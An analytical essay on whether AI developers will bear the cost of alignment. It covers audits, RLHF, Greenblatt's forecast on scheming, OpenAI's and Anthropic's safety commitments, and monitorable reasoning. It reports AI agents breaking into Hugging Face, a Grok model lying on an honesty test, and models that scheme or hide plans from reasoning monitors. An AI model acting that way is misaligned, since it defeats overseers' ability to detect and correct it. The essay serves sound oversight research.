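Outside audits may follow soon. On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed its AI accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to set up a safety team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same date, the companies are to announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas and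 prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

Auditors inside a company can see much more than a journalist with a user account. They can read records of what agents did, interview staff and examine near misses that never became public. They can also test the company's controls instead of the model, for example by slipping 100 examples of sabotage into the records of ordinary work and counting how many the monitor catches. The catch rate would measure part of an otherwise hidden problem, and regulators could compare it across companies.

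The arrangement has weaknesses. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company can miss the deadline without breaking the law. The companies also hire the auditors, which gives auditors who want repeat contracts a reason to be lenient. Tests with planted sabotage measure only how well a monitor catches the kinds of sabotage an auditor has thought of.

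Outside pressure may also reward the wrong measure, a danger Shlegeris raised. An auditor can easily confirm that a company monitors 99% of its agents' actions, but it is much harder to establish that the monitor would recognise a careful attempt at deception. If the standards due in January focus on coverage, developers could meet them in full and remain vulnerable to such deception, much as a provider can watermark its text with a method that fails when a few words are replaced with synonyms.

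Europe's ban took effect about eleven months after the Grok scandal, and the AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content took effect two years after the Act entered into force. If a misaligned model did serious damage with less warning than that, new legislation would come too late. Developers would have to respond as quickly as X did in January, using existing safeguards.

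## What developers have paid for alignment itself

The most direct evidence of whether developers will spend money on alignment is what they have already spent on it. The best-known alignment method they have paid for is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which nearly every chatbot company now uses.

The method has two stages. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the reward model's loss is

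−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score it gives an answer and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. In the second stage, the developer trains the chatbot to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

π is the chatbot during training, and π₀ is the same model before that training. KL measures how far the answers π tends to give have drifted from those of π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. Without the penalty, the chatbot might learn to write odd text that the reward model overrates.

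Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3 models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train the original GPT-3. Scores on some standard tests fell, but mixing in some of the original training text recovered most of the loss.

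Because the method made a small model more pleasant to use than one a hundred times its size, the running cost R in the adoption rule was effectively negative. Willing and unwilling developers would both adopt such a method, so its adoption does not change the probability that a developer is unwilling.

Human feedback also mainly corrects faults that people notice. Someone who can't spot the sabotage in a piece of code will rate the code highly, and the model learns from that rating.

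### Greenblatt's forecast

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt made a forecast about the faults that people don't notice. He put the odds at under 20% that a company could produce a strong safety case for the first AI systems that outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, if companies build them within four years. A strong safety case here is a structured, auditable argument that the company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, with a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

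Part of his reasoning was that the company would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable state hackers. He doubted that any company could do so in time without severely reducing its productivity.

The other part was about scheming, in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them. Even if the research went well, which he thought about 15% likely, he expected the evidence to lower the estimated chance of scheming only to about 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take a further twelvefold reduction. Monitoring a model and restricting what it can do might achieve much of that, but he saw a 40% chance that such measures couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research, adding the equivalent of six years of work on an optimistic guess, but the company would first need grounds to trust them.

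Greenblatt did not expect a company that failed to make its case to stop. Solving these problems would probably require a pause of many years, and a company that paused alone would no longer be competitive. He therefore expected even the more responsible companies to behave much like their competitors, delaying only briefly for safety and spending a small or moderate share of their resources directly on it. He doubted that companies would pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, though catching a model trying to escape might change some minds.

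He also would not always want a responsible company to pause. Such a company could use its powerful but unproven systems to reduce the danger from less careful competitors, which it couldn't do if it had dropped out. But he recognised that the leaders of every company are likely to find this argument convincing when applied to their own company.

Greenblatt reaches roughly the pessimists' conclusion without using developers' record on robustness. On his account, a developer may care a great deal and still refuse a costly alignment method because its competitors would not adopt it. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of indifference, but a model that no one has shown to be safe is equally dangerous whatever its makers' motives were.

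### A fifth of OpenAI's computing

In July 2023, OpenAI made the largest explicit promise of resources for alignment. It announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune magazine, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

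OpenAI's promise covered only computing secured by mid-2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. If the company set aside a fifth of its processors that July and its total then doubled every year, those processors would make up 2.5% of the total three years later. On this reading, the promise became easier to keep each year because it required a smaller share of the total.

Several of the excuses available for robustness methods don't apply here. Researchers can run experiments on separate machines, so the work required almost no integration, and nobody had to alter a product's weights or risk spoiling a launch. OpenAI also couldn't say that an outsider had overestimated the value of the work, since it had chosen the figure itself. It may have found after ChatGPT's success that processors were worth far more in other uses, but pessimists predict that companies will drop safety commitments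 when they become more expensive to keep.

The sources were mostly anonymous, and some had reason to be unhappy. The research might also have found nothing, so OpenAI's choice doesn't show how much it would spend on a method that worked. Even so, if the reporting is right, this is the clearest recorded case of a developer refusing resources for alignment.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's next test concerned a safeguard for a finished model. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to levels of danger. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, complained that this level also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model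 deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The complaint mattered legally because a California law, SB 53, had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and the company had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI saw no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

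Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that the policy didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release rather than in the document announcing it.

The system card also indicates what the stricter safeguard would have involved. For five months OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for signs of misalignment, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitor worked after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal use. A monitor that could prevent harm would have to check risky actions before the model took them, and OpenAI's engineers would have to wait for those checks.

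If OpenAI's reading was right, it refused nothing. If the critics were right, it had most of a safeguard running and chose to narrow the rule when it could have held the model back until the rest was ready. Outsiders had no referee to turn to before the release. As Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out, no independent body settles such disputes, and SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. (Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project's own investigations, so it comes from OpenAI's accuser.)

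Gallagher describes a more blatant case at xAI. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. Complying with the limit would have meant retraining or withholding one product.

OpenAI's argument from autonomy became much harder to make in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that several experts said the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company didn't answer the magazine's specific questions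 about the level, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' later article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the pause covered parts of OpenAI's frontier development. Then, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

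In February, OpenAI would not hold back a model over a risk it considered hypothetical, but from July it accepted interruptions over a risk that had made headlines. This fits the rule that visible failures create pressure, and it supports Greenblatt's exception for models caught misbehaving. A model that schemed successfully would not be caught, so it would not create that pressure.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

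In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. In the case of the constitutional classifiers, this promise was the strongest sign that a developer might accept a cost of unknown size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic dropped this core commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in and made unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

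Karnofsky's point is a serious one. A rule that demands a ruinous sacrifice once a test comes out badly gives everyone who runs the test a reason to want a good result, and a milder rule might produce more honest testing. But the change also bears out the pessimists on one matter. The developer with the best reputation for safety had made an open-ended promise, and it withdrew the promise when keeping it began to look expensive. (The older version was already less absolute than people often assumed, because it allowed Anthropic to relax its requirements if a competitor went ahead without adequate safeguards.)

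The classifiers stayed in place. What Anthropic gave up was the obligation to do more, at whatever cost, when the next danger arrived.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that none of its remaining promises required. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

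At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Some reports conflated the training delay with a separate measure, the pause on general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The release pause was therefore a sacrifice for robustness. In the same passage, Amodei described a sacrifice closer to alignment: Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while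 it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, so each week of delay now means giving up more progress than it used to.

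The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous AI would arrive a median of two to three days later, about 6% of the six weeks. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The gap arises because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not the research behind it. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues. When the run begins in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned by then.

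In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

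Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost indescribably inadequate. Even if the most dangerous systems were six model generations away, the waits would total only twelve weeks.

These critics are measuring how much safety the public gets, not how much Anthropic gives up. A company can lose several weeks of sales from a better model and still postpone the danger by only a few days. The company's loss matters more for predicting whether developers will accept costly methods, while the length of the delay matters more for predicting whether that will be enough.

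### Whether Anthropic really paid

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm how much it gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that the company's own statements are the only source for the original date, the new date and the judgement that the work is finished. Anthropic had already told investors, in its prospectus of 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to harden its protection against theft of the weights. The sceptic treats this as evidence of a real delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure also suggests that a good part of the delay went to security against theft, which Anthropic needs for commercial reasons too.

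The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the news, according to WPXI. But the stock was about to join a set of global indexes, which forced some funds to buy it, so we can't use the price to estimate what the delay cost.

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. His best example is probably Mythos, which he says the company held back from February to June 2026, likely losing much of a lead of several months. A reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't. For example, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the access an employee would have. The evaluators are inside, but the companies that made this promise have not given them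 all of that access, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier, temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he said companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place, and that these still seemed to be missing.

### How the costs compare

The costs come in different units, and developers have published few of them in money.

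| Measure | Main purpose | Size of the cost | Did the developer bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on GPT-3 | Alignment and usefulness | Under 2% of training computing | Yes, and the product improved |
| Filtering training data | Preventing misuse | Under 1% of training computing | Some developers, to an unknown extent |
| Constitutional classifiers | Preventing misuse | 23.7% more computing in early tests, later about 1% | Yes, at Anthropic |
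| Holding back Mythos | Preventing misuse | About four months | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI's pledge | Alignment research | A fifth of its computing as of mid-2023 | No, according to people familiar with the team |
| Stricter monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex | Catching misalignment | Unknown | No; OpenAI says its policy did not require it |
| Delaying pretraining | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Yes, by Anthropic's account |

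This example uses invented numbers to compare the largest of these costs. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing to serve its models, and its next model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year. Classifiers that add 23.7% to the computing bill cost $2.4 billion a year, and classifiers that add 1% cost $100 million. A six-week delay loses 6/52 of $20 billion, or about $2.3 billion, but only once. If the developer also spends $10 billion a year on computing for research and training, giving a fifth of that to alignment costs $2 billion a year.

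On these figures, what Anthropic gave up in November is about equal to the cost of running the early classifiers for a year, and more than twenty times the yearly cost of the current ones. Nothing developers have actually paid for alignment so far bears out the pessimists' fifth step, that alignment may cost far more than robustness. The delay is also well within the limits that Greenblatt set in 2025. However, it was short, and the company that accepted it was one of the more responsible ones and was near the front of the field at the time.

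A delay is also easier to accept than a lasting burden because a delay ends. An alignment method that made every answer 20% more expensive would cost the developer money for as long as it sold the model.

### Reasoning that people can read

The closest thing to a costly alignment method now in use may be restricting models to reasoning in words that people can read. Today's leading models mostly reason this way before they act, so a monitor can check their reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. A developer could instead let a model pass its internal activations back through itself many times before it writes anything, or let several agents exchange activations directly. Activations can carry more information than words, so such models might be more capable, but people couldn't read this kind of reasoning, which researchers call "neuralese".

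In September 2026 Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asked companies to share evidence of how architectures and training methods affect the ability to monitor a model. Asking developers to notify each other before they train a model whose reasoning nobody can read would demand more. Giving notice would require no computing, but competitors would learn which design a company is betting on. Companies therefore have a motive to resist, and their resistance would be better evidence of how much they value trade secrets than of how much performance they would sacrifice.

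It is harder to say whether a company will give up performance to keep a model's reasoning readable. The essay *What is neuralese?* accuses OpenAI of taking an intermediate step towards unreadable reasoning, and predicts that AI companies will go further unless regulation or an employee revolt stops them. According to the essay, OpenAI has replied that the model takes few hidden steps before its readable reasoning starts, so little is lost, and that monitoring a model's reasoning was never a perfect or permanent solution.

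The first reply is a factual claim that outside researchers could check if they had the evidence Redwood asks for. The second is more worrying because almost any safeguard is imperfect and temporary, so a developer could use the same argument to drop whichever one had become inconvenient. According to Mathur, Anthropic says that it assesses how major algorithmic advances affect monitoring before it uses them in training. It hasn't said what loss of monitorability would make it give up an advance that worked.

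Readable reasoning is still not a proven alignment method. It has helped to expose misbehaviour, but a model that knew its reasoning was monitored might learn to keep its plans out of the text. A developer that abandons readable reasoning can truthfully say that it is unproven.

The same is true of everything else developers have taken on or refused. OpenAI's pledge was for research, Anthropic's delay provided more time, and the monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex was meant to catch misalignment, not to remove it. No one has yet offered developers an expensive alignment method that demonstrably works on very capable models, so the prediction that they would refuse one has not been fully tested. A proper test would need a method with strong evidence behind it and a lasting cost, and a competitor ready to sell a similar model without that method.
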